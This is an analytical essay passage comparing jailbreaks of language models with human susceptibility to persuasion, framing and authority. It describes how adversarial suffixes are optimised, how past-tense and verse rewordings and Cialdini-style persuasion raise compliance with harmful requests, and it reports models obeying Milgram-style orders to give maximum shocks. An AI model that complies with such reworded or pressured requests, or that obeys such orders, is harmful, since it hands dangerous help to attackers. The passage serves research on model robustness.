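An attacker can change an image too faintly for people to notice, but a reader can see every word added or replaced in a text. Text therefore allows a plainer test of whether people share a model's weakness, because we can ask whether someone who read the same words would act differently. Many of the strings that subvert language models obviously would not change what a person does, so text provides the best evidence for the alien-trigger view.

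### Suffixes found by calculation

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed how to calculate them. They added a suffix of 20 tokens to the unchanged harmful request, and a program altered the suffix until the model complied. The program tried to make the model begin with an agreeable sentence that repeated the request, because a model that has begun that way usually carries on. It didn't aim for a particular harmful answer, since a request can have many. The sentence had to repeat the request because, if the target had been only an agreeable first word, the program might have found a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

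In symbols, the program looks for

$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log p(t_j \mid r_j, s)$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are harmful requests and $t_j$ is the agreeable opening for request $j$. The term $p(t_j \mid r_j, s)$ is the probability that the model starts with that opening after reading the request and the suffix $s$. The best suffix, $s^{*}$, makes all the openings as probable as possible at once, so an attacker can reuse it on new requests. There are far too many possible suffixes to try them all. The program uses white-box access to estimate which replacement tokens would help, tests some of them and keeps the best, then repeats the process.

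Nothing in the formula favours sense or grammar, so the result usually reads as gibberish. But one suffix contained a readable instruction to restate the first sentence with an agreeable word in front, which is almost exactly what the researchers had set the program to achieve. The search had started from an arbitrary string and found a trick that human jailbreakers already used. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such fragments became more common when the search covered several requests and models. At least some suffixes therefore work through competing objectives, one of the two causes of jailbreaks proposed in *Jailbroken*.

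A suffix calculated on 25 requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, worked on 98% of new requests to the same model. Suffixes calculated on small open models also transferred to commercial models whose parameters the researchers couldn't read. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of requests made plainly, 47.4% with the best single suffix, and 86.6% when the researchers tried several suffixes and counted a success if any worked. For GPT-4, the three figures were 8.0%, 34.5% and 46.9%. Claude 2 never complied with more than 2.1% of requests.

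Part of the explanation may be that Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's replies. In image research, attacks transfer especially well between a model and one trained to imitate it. But the suffixes also had some success against Google's PaLM 2 and an earlier Claude, so this can't be the whole explanation. Zou and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. They also mention the theory that networks learn useful patterns that people don't notice, which Ilyas and colleagues had supported with their mislabelled pictures. Suffixes transferred less well when the search ran too long, apparently because they became fitted to the quirks of the models used to calculate them. People don't read in tokens and haven't learned language from the same data, so there is little reason to expect these suffixes to transfer to them.

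When researchers joined three suffixes into a longer one, GPT-4's compliance rate fell because it more often failed to interpret the message and replied with a request for clarification. Most people would respond that way to any of these strings.

The original suffixes are unlikely to work on 2026 models. The researchers gave their results to the affected companies before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. Das, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts*, cite tests in which Google's Gemini 1.5 resisted nonsense strings better than earlier models but was still vulnerable to readable text. They also turned nonsense suffixes into ordinary sentences, and attacks using these sometimes succeeded. A fresh search might still find gibberish that subverts a current model, especially one whose parameters are public. But reviewers can easily spot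 nonsense, so attackers have a reason to prefer readable text whether or not models have become more humanlike.

### Glitch tokens

Someone has to search for a calculated suffix, but some strings cause trouble by accident. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that versions of GPT-3 could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". When asked to, a model might answer with an unrelated word, such as "distribute", or avoid the question. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the case in *If Anyone Builds It* as a sign of an inhuman psychology.

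Models probably mishandle strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" because they learned almost nothing about them in training. Before training a model, developers build its vocabulary by running a program over a sample of text, and strings that occur often enough in the sample get their own token. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the name of a Reddit user who posted constantly in a forum where people count upwards together. The name was common enough in the sample to get a token but apparently almost absent from the text used to train the model. Training adjusts the numbers that represent a token when the token turns up, so the numbers for this one stayed close to their arbitrary starting values.

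OpenAI's later models use vocabularies in which that name is no longer a single token. Researchers have since found other undertrained tokens in many models, and a model released in 2026 could have some too if its vocabulary and training text don't match. Developers can look for these tokens and remove them, so this is one of the easier alien triggers to fix.

This fault has no human counterpart with the same cause. Someone reading a word for the first time can still spell it, sound it out and copy it, because they can see its letters. A model that receives the whole name as one token isn't given its letters.

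Meaningless words do affect people in a different way. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), people chose between options for 50 items made of invented words. The researchers measured agreement on each item by its entropy,

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of people who chose the option on the left. An even split gives 1, and complete agreement gives 0. The lowest value in the first experiment was 0.29, which means that about 95% of people made the same choice, although other items split them evenly. The researchers attribute the agreement to cues in the form of the words, and found that language models show little of this sensitivity. Here meaningless strings move people more than machines. But leaning towards one invented word over another, when neither choice is wrong, is nothing like being subverted.

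### Requests in the past tense and in verse

Rewordings test the comparison with humans better than gibberish does, because a person can understand them. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the team had 30 seconds per request to rephrase the readable part. Nearly all of the requests then worked, often after a change as small as replacing one ordinary phrase with another.

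In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reworded requests for harmful instructions as questions about how people had done such things in the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. When the researchers tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each request, at least one version worked for 88% of them, so the increase reflects repeated attempts as well as the change in wording. Putting the requests in the future tense worked less well, which suggests that the model treated questions about the past as less harmful.

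Changing the apparent purpose of a question would also work on people, up to a point. A chemistry teacher may happily explain how a wartime factory operated but refuse to help a student build one. The teacher would probably notice if the history lesson turned into working instructions, whereas the model often failed to detect this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that they could train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests by adding examples of them to its training data. This fits mismatched generalisation, the other cause proposed in *Jailbroken*, because the refusals had not extended to a wording that the earlier training missed. The fix is easy and the result is well known, so the leading models of 2026 have probably had such training, but it would protect them only against this rewording.

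Verse had a similar effect a year later. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short scene that ended in an explicit harmful instruction. They gave each poem once to 25 models from nine companies, and on average the models complied 62% of the time. They then had a model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, which raised the average compliance rate from 8% to 43%. The second result is better evidence about the effect of verse because each poem can be compared with its prose version.

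Behind these averages are large differences between companies. DeepSeek's models complied with 10% of the requests in prose and 72% once they were converted to verse, while OpenAI's went from 1.8% to 8.7% and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, complied slightly less often with verse than with prose. Some companies' models were nearly immune, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on how each company does its safety training, rather than on something deep about how all language models work. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't settle how 2026 models respond to verse, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already closed most of this gap.

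More capable models were sometimes more vulnerable. GPT-5 complied with 6.1% of the requests converted into poems, compared with 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have failed to understand the requests in the poems. GPT-3.5 Turbo had been less vulnerable than GPT-4 to requests in Base64 for the same reason.

The figures also need some caution because other language models did most of the judging. They marked a reply unsafe if it went along with the request at all, so a "success" was not always a usable harmful answer. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a probable lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that such judges tend to overcount unsafe replies.

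They also did not find out which feature of the poems mattered. If it was metaphor, the poems may have worked by disguising the request, as a euphemism might disguise one from a person. If it was rhythm or line breaks, the trigger has much less of a human parallel, because those change nothing about what the user wants. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) favours a third explanation, that safety training fails to carry over from instructional prose to other styles, of which verse would be only one.

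Bisconti and colleagues begin with Plato, who wanted to keep poets out of the ideal city because their art could distort judgement. But Plato was worried about what poetry makes people feel and admire. A bank clerk who won't disclose a customer's balance is unlikely to give in because the caller asks in rhyme, and would probably become more suspicious. When a request is plainly harmful, verse seems to be a trigger that works on models but has no human equivalent.

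### How consistent current models are on easy questions

If models are sensitive to trivial rewordings in general, their answers to harmless questions should change too. The closest test of current models is *Humanity's First Exam*, which groups its 544 questions into families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

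The five best models' drop from about 97% on single tries to 86% when they had to be consistent sounds like evidence that small changes throw them off, but much of it could be arithmetic. A model that made unrelated slips on 3% of questions would get four in a row right only

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

or 89% of the time. The remaining difference is small, and several of its possible causes have nothing to do with wording. Most of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the variants could alter the picture as well as the words. And because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already tripped up some model, the exam overrepresents hard ones.

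The five best models could answer every family correctly at least some of the time, but they didn't always do so. Weaker models were far less consistent. For one of the 18 models, the gap between what it got right at its best and what it got right every time was 80 percentage points.

Rewording an easy question rarely changes the answer leading models give, but putting a request in verse often changed whether the models of 2025 refused it. These findings come from different models and different tests, but we would expect this contrast if the weakness were mainly in refusal, which models learn late and from fewer examples, rather than in their grasp of language as a whole.

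### Wording that changes human decisions

Rewording a choice can change what people choose. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes described by deaths instead. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

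The 50-percentage-point shift is larger than the average effect of turning requests into verse. This framing effect is probably the best human counterpart to a trivial rewording, because people decide differently even though both descriptions give the same outcomes. Some psychologists dispute this, arguing that readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would mean the two descriptions aren't equivalent.

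Even if they are, the framing effect resembles a jailbreak only in that wording changes the response. The usual explanation of the framing effect is that people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. Nothing like that explains why a model refuses a request in prose and grants it in verse. Framing also shifts people between two programmes, neither of which is forbidden or clearly wrong, while a jailbreak gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse.

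An experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in 1978 comes closer to that, because it measured compliance. A researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a library photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the researcher only said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain the need to go first. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content.

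Langer's results closely resemble those of Ye and colleagues, who planted fake reasoning in a model's input and found that absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. The resemblance ends when the request gets bigger. For 20 pages, 24% of people agreed when given no reason, 24% when given an empty one, and 42% when given a real one. People evidently started to pay attention once agreeing would inconvenience them. The model accepted silly reasons even for requests it would normally refuse, where an empty reason should have stopped working. Only about 15 people heard each version of Langer's small request, so the percentages are rough estimates.

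Questions with a false premise can mislead people and models in the same way. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the story is about Noah. They do notice the error if the question names someone who fits the story less well, such as Nixon. Readers seem to check only roughly whether the words match what they remember, and Moses, another biblical patriarch, is close enough to Noah. False-premise questions were also one of the five main types in Kelly and colleagues' collection of simple AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. The cause could conceivably be the same, since a model could also be relying on a rough match. But overlooking Moses means missing an error, which is very different from breaking a rule.

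None of these effects is meaningless in the way that a calculated suffix is. The clearest human example of a trigger without meaning is flashing light. In December 1997 an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* flashed red and blue about 12 times a second, and nearly 700 viewers in Japan, most of them children, went to hospital with seizures and other symptoms. Common sense doesn't protect a susceptible person, because the flashes act directly on the brain's visual system rather than through the person's beliefs.

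Photosensitive epilepsy is rare, however, affecting roughly one person in 4,000, whereas a good adversarial suffix works on nearly every copy of a model. A seizure also gives an attacker very little control. Triggering one can injure a guard but can't make the guard hand over the keys. It is more like a glitch token, which makes a model malfunction, than a jailbreak, which makes a model competently do a task the attacker chose.

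### Algorithms that search for human weaknesses

All these human examples came from psychologists' ideas or from accidents. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan had an algorithm search for ways to steer people, which is much closer to what Zou and colleagues did to language models.

They couldn't train the algorithm on people directly, because it needed far too many practice rounds. Instead, they recorded people playing a simple game under normal conditions and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move. This network served as a substitute for the human mind, much as Vicuna had served as a substitute for ChatGPT. A second network, the adversary, was trained against it until it could steer the substitute's choices. The researchers then tested the adversary on new human players.

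In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if the chosen square held a reward. The adversary decided in advance of each choice which squares held one, and its goal was to make players prefer one square, the target. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither was better overall. Over $T$ turns, its task was to find

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{target}]\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{target}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{other}} = 25$$

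where $a_t$ is the player's choice on turn $t$, and each $r_t$ is 1 if that square holds a reward on that turn and 0 if not. The bracketed sum counts the turns on which the player picks the target.

The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target until the player had settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player would not see them. If the player strayed, it briefly increased the target's rewards.

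The method closely matches an adversarial attack on a machine, but it worked by giving players misleading evidence, whereas a string of gibberish gives a model no comparable reason to comply. Players who kept choosing the target had seen it rewarded more often, so it was sensible to prefer it. Like the finance worker at Arup, they reasoned acceptably from facts that someone had selected to mislead them.

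The attack also transferred badly. Dezfouli and colleagues had trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. This adversary achieved only 58% against the network that imitated people, and the one designed for people achieved only 55% against Q-learning. People and Q-learning both learn from rewards, but they were exploitable in different ways. This supports the argument from access, since the attacker did much better with a detailed model of the right target.

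In the second game, players had to press a key whenever they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on 10% of 350 turns. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual player. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when players were more likely to make mistakes. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but it is perhaps the nearest human equivalent to an alien trigger in these experiments, because the order of circles and triangles has no meaning and gives no reason to act, yet it led people to break an instruction they were trying to follow more often.

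The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units and could invest some of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It had learned the basic confidence trick without any information about con artists, just as the suffix search had found a trick that jailbreakers use. Another adversary, trained to equalize earnings, used the same technique to make the outcome fairer.

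The players had little money at stake, at most 50 cents in the first game and a few dollars in the third, so these results are weak evidence about decisions that matter more. They do show that a systematic search can find human weaknesses, and the ones it found (trust, habit and tiredness) were ordinary.

### Gibberish and the human brain

Greta Tuckute and colleagues ran a comparable search with language in 2024. They scanned the brains of people reading 1,000 varied sentences, then used a GPT model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network, the set of brain areas that responds to language. They used these predictions to pick new sentences meant to increase or suppress the network's activity, and both kinds had the intended effect in new participants.

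The sentences that drove activity up tended to be surprising and somewhat odd, while the suppressing ones were simple and predictable. Complete nonsense excites these areas much less than sentences do, and neuroscientists commonly use the difference between responses to sentences and to lists of invented words to locate the language network. People may therefore have some protection from gibberish because the parts of the brain that interpret language respond only weakly to it. A language model has to process gibberish with the same machinery it uses for any other text.

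Tuckute and colleagues changed their participants' brain activity, but the participants only read sentences, and nobody broke a rule or did anything unusual as a result. The experiment shows that part of the search Zou and colleagues ran on models is possible on people. It did not test whether the search can find text that makes people break rules, which is the effect that makes a suffix dangerous.

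Nobody has found a meaningless string that makes a person abandon a rule. A guard who opens a door for someone with the right password is following the rules, even if the password is a string of random characters. Defenders of the argument from access can reply that nobody has been able to search properly. The image experiments give them some support, because researchers found perturbations that change what people see only once they had better models of human vision. There is no similar evidence for text yet.

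Someone could test this by combining the two methods. They would fit a network to the decisions people make after reading many different messages, then search for messages that change those decisions. The search would probably find flattery and false urgency long before it found anything like a gibberish suffix. The adversary in the trust game also found a familiar tactic, generosity followed by betrayal.

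## Whether authority, commitment and flattery work on models as they do on people

The adversary in the trust game found a con artist's tactic by trial and error. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, has spent decades studying such tactics in people and groups them under seven principles, including deference to authority and consistency with earlier commitments. In 2025 and 2026, Cialdini and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested all seven on language models. Each principle made the models more likely to comply, and the researchers called the models "parahuman" because they respond to social pressure as if they were human.

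This result is consistent with both the alien view and the view that people have the same kind of weakness. To choose between them, we need to know whether persuasion works on models in the same way and for the same reasons as it does on people.

### The Wharton experiments

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) for help making six regulated drugs and drug ingredients. For each of seven persuasion principles, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

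Another model graded each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Partial compliance meant naming ingredients but withholding details such as quantities. According to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), the overall compliance rates include partial compliance, so they overstate how often a model gave usable instructions. Human raters checked 70 of the conversations, and their grades correlated with the model's at about 0.73, so they could still have disagreed on many individual grades. But the same model graded replies to both types of prompt, so its errors probably affect the overall compliance rates more than the difference between the two types.

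Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The results for each principle started from very different levels, so it helps to compare them by their odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the compliance rate with persuasion and $p_0$ is the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means that persuasion made no difference.

| Principle | Typical change from the control | Control | Persuasion | Odds ratio |
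|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble to help the model | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | The system is about to restart | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
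| Social proof | Other students often look into the same thing | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Unity | A sister asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed a rise, 19 of them statistically significant. Commitment had by far the largest effect. Without it, the average rise would have been about 12 percentage points instead of 16. Praise added only 7 points, less than one might expect with systems trained to please.

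The same group's pilot study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect. The researchers held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that doesn't reason before answering. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug, and persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%. The smaller effect in 2026 suggests that newer models are harder to persuade, but the two results can't be compared directly because the requests also changed, and one of the pilot's requests, insulting a user who asked for it, was nearly harmless. The 2026 study also doesn't show how much reasoning helped, because the researchers switched it on for every model.

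The ranking of the principles changed too. When GPT-4o mini had only a minute to help, its compliance with the insult request rose from 13% to 85%, but time pressure added only 9 points in the later study. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) found that the ranking also differed among six open models. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

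### What the controls leave open

Several of the cues were part of an imagined scene. In the authority and unity prompts, the model was a chemistry student approached by someone with a question. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one drug rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was a sister instead of a stranger. Both versions used the same scene, so the fiction alone can't explain the rise. But a stranger asking how to make a controlled drug is suspicious, and some of the rise may have come from removing that suspicion rather than from family loyalty.

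The control results support this reading. The control for commitment was just the question, with no scene and no earlier exchange, and the models complied 47% of the time. They complied less often with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity, so asking plainly worked better than bringing in a famous scientist or praising the model. Compliance with the seven control prompts, which were supposed to be free of persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than any of the principles produced.

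The experiment is still good evidence that adding a cue to a given prompt raises compliance. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary persuasion is a good way to jailbreak a model. The exceptions are commitment and perhaps social proof, which both did far better than the bare question.

The scarcity cue was the least human of the seven. The request looked like a message to software, and the time pressure came from a countdown to a restart. The researchers told Dolan they had to hide this countdown in a long list of dull information, because newer models would otherwise treat the deadline as probably invented. An employee might hurry if the office was about to close, but nobody would try to rush a person with a hidden countdown to a restart.

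Meincke and colleagues also tried requests about many substances first, and kept those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. This is sensible, because a cue can't raise a compliance rate that is already 100%, and a small effect wouldn't show up if the model always refused. But the results don't show that persuasion would work on the requests that developers worry about most, which models refuse far more consistently.

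The researchers also did not put the same requests to people. A chemistry student might have complied much more readily for a sister than for a famous scientist, or might have refused both. The word "parahuman" therefore depends on a comparison with older experiments, in which people faced very different requests.

### A foot in the door

Commitment has the closest human parallel. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a caller ask women in Palo Alto, California, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Of the women who had received no earlier call, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days before. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. The odds ratio is about 4, not far from the 5.5 for commitment in the Wharton study.

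The match in size is probably a coincidence. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the studies that followed and found a weak effect, with nearly half showing no effect or the opposite one. In a review the next year, James Dillard and colleagues found that the correlation between the earlier request and later agreement was below 0.2 even under favourable conditions. A rise from 47% to 83% would be unusually large for people.

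Freedman and Fraser also used controls that the Wharton study lacks. Some women agreed to answer the questions about soap but the caller never asked them, and 33% of this group later agreed to the visit. Others only heard about the survey, and 28% agreed. Most of the effect therefore came from having done the small favour. The Wharton study compares a model that has just answered an easier chemistry question with one that has had no earlier exchange.

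The pilot contains a rough substitute. In one of its control conditions, GPT-4o mini first agreed to help with an unspecified task, with no time limit, and then received the request for an insult. It complied 13% of the time, compared with 19% when users simply asked, so a general promise to help seems not to have increased compliance. When the model had just called the user something milder, it complied every time. Noughabi and Zarrinkalam's results are consistent with this. Their prompts appealed to commitment only through wording, without first getting the model to grant a request, and commitment ranked fifth or sixth of the seven principles on all six models.

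In both people and models, then, doing the first favour matters more than agreeing to it. But a model might comply for a simpler reason than a wish to be consistent. When one chemistry question has already received a full answer, the most likely text after a second question is another full answer. An agreeable opening works in much the same way in the jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues studied.

The usual explanation of the effect in people is that, having helped once, they see themselves as helpful and act accordingly. Freedman and Fraser's second experiment fits this explanation. They asked homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving on their front lawns, and 17% agreed. Among people who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful two weeks earlier, nearly half agreed, although the cause, the type of favour and the person asking were all different.

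A model that keeps no memory between conversations can't show an effect like that. Within a conversation, researchers could test whether an unrelated favour also works. If only similar favours work, the model is probably continuing a pattern. Success with an unrelated favour would be much better evidence for something like a human sense of commitment.

### Obedience to authority in people

The Wharton authority prompt only mentioned a famous scientist, while the best-known human experiments on authority involved direct orders. In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported an experiment with 40 men who believed they were helping with a study of memory. Each man was told to give another person, the "learner", an electric shock for each wrong answer and to increase the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the man hesitated, the experimenter told him to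 continue. Twenty-six of the 40 went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

Few people expected this result. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that when Milgram described the study to 14 psychology students at Yale, they predicted on average that 1.2% of people would go to the end. Krueger's argument that we can guess fairly well how people will behave in new situations looks too optimistic in this case.

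The 65% obedience rate comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only read out the questions, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When participants could choose the level of shock themselves, only one of 40 went to the maximum. Only 4 of 40 obeyed to the end when two other "teachers", both actors, refused to go on, and only 3 of 20 did when the learner was a friend or relative. Haslam and colleagues also note troubling discrepancies between Milgram's published account and what happened in the laboratory.

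Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping for ethical reasons at 150 volts, when the learner first cries out. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. Of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts, 79% continued to the maximum of 450. At the same rate, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached the maximum (0.70 × 0.79). This is only an estimate, but it suggests that people had not become much more resistant to authority in four decades.

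Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's participants obeyed. Milgram thought they had stopped seeing themselves as responsible and become instruments of the experimenter's wishes. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation increasingly unconvincing. *Engaged followership and toxic science* argues that people go along when they believe in the cause, in this case science. In interviews with 46 of the participants, 11 said without prompting that they continued because the experiment was important. Other explanations in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* include a social norm against openly defying authority and a tendency to carry on with whatever one has started.

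In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience at work. A caller who claimed to be a doctor told 22 hospital nurses to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label listed a daily maximum of 10 milligrams, and the hospital's rules forbade nurses to take such an order by phone from a doctor they didn't know. Twenty-one of the 22 were on their way to give the drug when an observer stopped them. Yet when the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse.

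Hofling's experiment resembles an attack on an AI agent more than Milgram's does, because a stranger used a false identity to get a worker to break a rule meant to prevent harm. A later experiment shows how much the surroundings matter. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar order on 18 nurses, but used a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only two were prepared to give the overdose, even though the caller used the name of a real doctor. Schneier and Raghavan say models lack such defences, including knowledge of the drug and a colleague to ask.

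### Models in Milgram's experiment

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 open models in the position of Milgram's participants. Scripted software played the experimenter and the learner. Each model had 12 buttons for increasingly severe shocks and had to begin each reply with a word indicating whether it had pressed the next button or refused. After each refusal the experimenter insisted more strongly, and a sixth refusal ended the run.

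In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's closest version of Milgram's experiment, models pressed the button for the final shock in 65 of 330 runs, or about 20%. Three models accounted for 63 of those 65 runs, while MiniMax-M2.5 usually refused at the first or second button. All 40 of Milgram's participants went to at least 300 volts, so the models differed from each other far more than those men did. Pihlakas and Dagohoy emphasise that most models reached or approached the final shock, often while expressing distress, as Milgram's participants did, but that summary covers eight conditions and includes models that came close only once or twice.

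The other conditions suggest that the model's obedience was affected by how much of its own past replies it could read. In some runs, the researchers deleted the model's comments from the record and left only the words showing whether it had pressed each button. This raised the number of final shocks from 65 to 105. DeepSeek-V3 went from none to 18 in 30 runs, although the experimenter gave the same orders.

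Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue any pattern in the text, such as a column of button presses. That sounds like the human tendency to carry on with whatever one has begun, but the deleted comments may also have included the model's objections and its reasons for concern. Milgram's participants could remember that they had just protested, whereas a model has no record of its protests if the software has removed them.

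The researchers tried two other changes. In one, the software pressed every second button and recorded the press as the model's own. This raised the number of final shocks to 101, but it also halved the model's opportunities to refuse, so the result doesn't show much about the effect of precedent. In the other, the experimenter responded to a fifth refusal by threatening to shut the model down unless it complied. The models then gave the final shock in 61 runs, four fewer than without the threat, though one might expect a comparable threat to make a person more likely to comply.

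Some of the obedience also came from how the software handled replies. Models sometimes refused without using the required format. The software then discarded the reply and asked again, and the next reply might comply. Repeated format errors eventually counted as a refusal. A human experimenter would have understood "no" however the participant phrased it, but real AI agents do run on software that treats replies this way.

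A second replication produced far more obedience. In CTech's interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes running the experiment 80 times with agents built on Gemini, Kimi and two versions of ChatGPT. The agent went to 450 volts in 79% of the runs. When asked afterwards to judge what they had done, the agents rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood right and wrong and obeyed anyway.

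The 79% may not be comparable to Milgram's 65%, because if an agent refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. Milgram's experiment is among the most famous in psychology, and in the usual account the participant obeys. An agent that imagines being that participant may simply be continuing a familiar story.

A simpler test of authority is to vary how much of it a speaker appears to have. *Measuring epistemic phase transitions in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, did this with seven models and measured how often they went along with wrong claims. The post describes the results with the curve

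$$P(\text{comply} \mid k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (k - k^{*})}}$$

where $k$ is the strength of the authority, $k^{*}$ is the strength at which the model complies half the time, and $\beta$ is how steeply compliance rises around that point. The rise was steep, and the threshold $k^{*}$ varied about threefold between models. People also respond to the strength of an authority: in Milgram's experiments, obedience fell to 20% when an apparent fellow participant took over from the scientist. But Milgram changed several other things at the same time, so we can't draw the human curve from those results.

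### When the model can tell which experiment it is in

Models' training data includes accounts of famous experiments such as Milgram's, so any imitation of one is hard to interpret. To test how much this matters, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran several classic experiments with and without naming them in the model's instructions, using both the textbook version and a version with invented content.

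One of them was Solomon Asch's experiment on conformity. A participant says which of three lines matches another line, after several actors all give the same wrong answer. People go along with the group roughly a third of the time. The three models tested almost never went along with it when Bose didn't name the experiment. When Bose named it, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B went along with the group in 83.3% of trials, while the two Llama models still gave the right answer. In some replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the right answer and then said it would follow the group.

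When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate fell to 39.2%. Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials when its instructions both named the experiment and described it as warm and cooperative, but in only 3.8% with the invented symbols. Llama seems to have been reproducing one particular experiment from its training data. Bose cautions that naming the experiment might also work as a hint about what to do, even if the model doesn't recognise the experiment.

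Bose ran four further experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. In one, on favouritism towards one's own group, the model often refused to take part, which makes its remaining answers hard to interpret. None of the other three followed the human pattern:

| Effect | People | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Framing (gains or losses) | About 50 points | 2 points unnamed, 62 points named |
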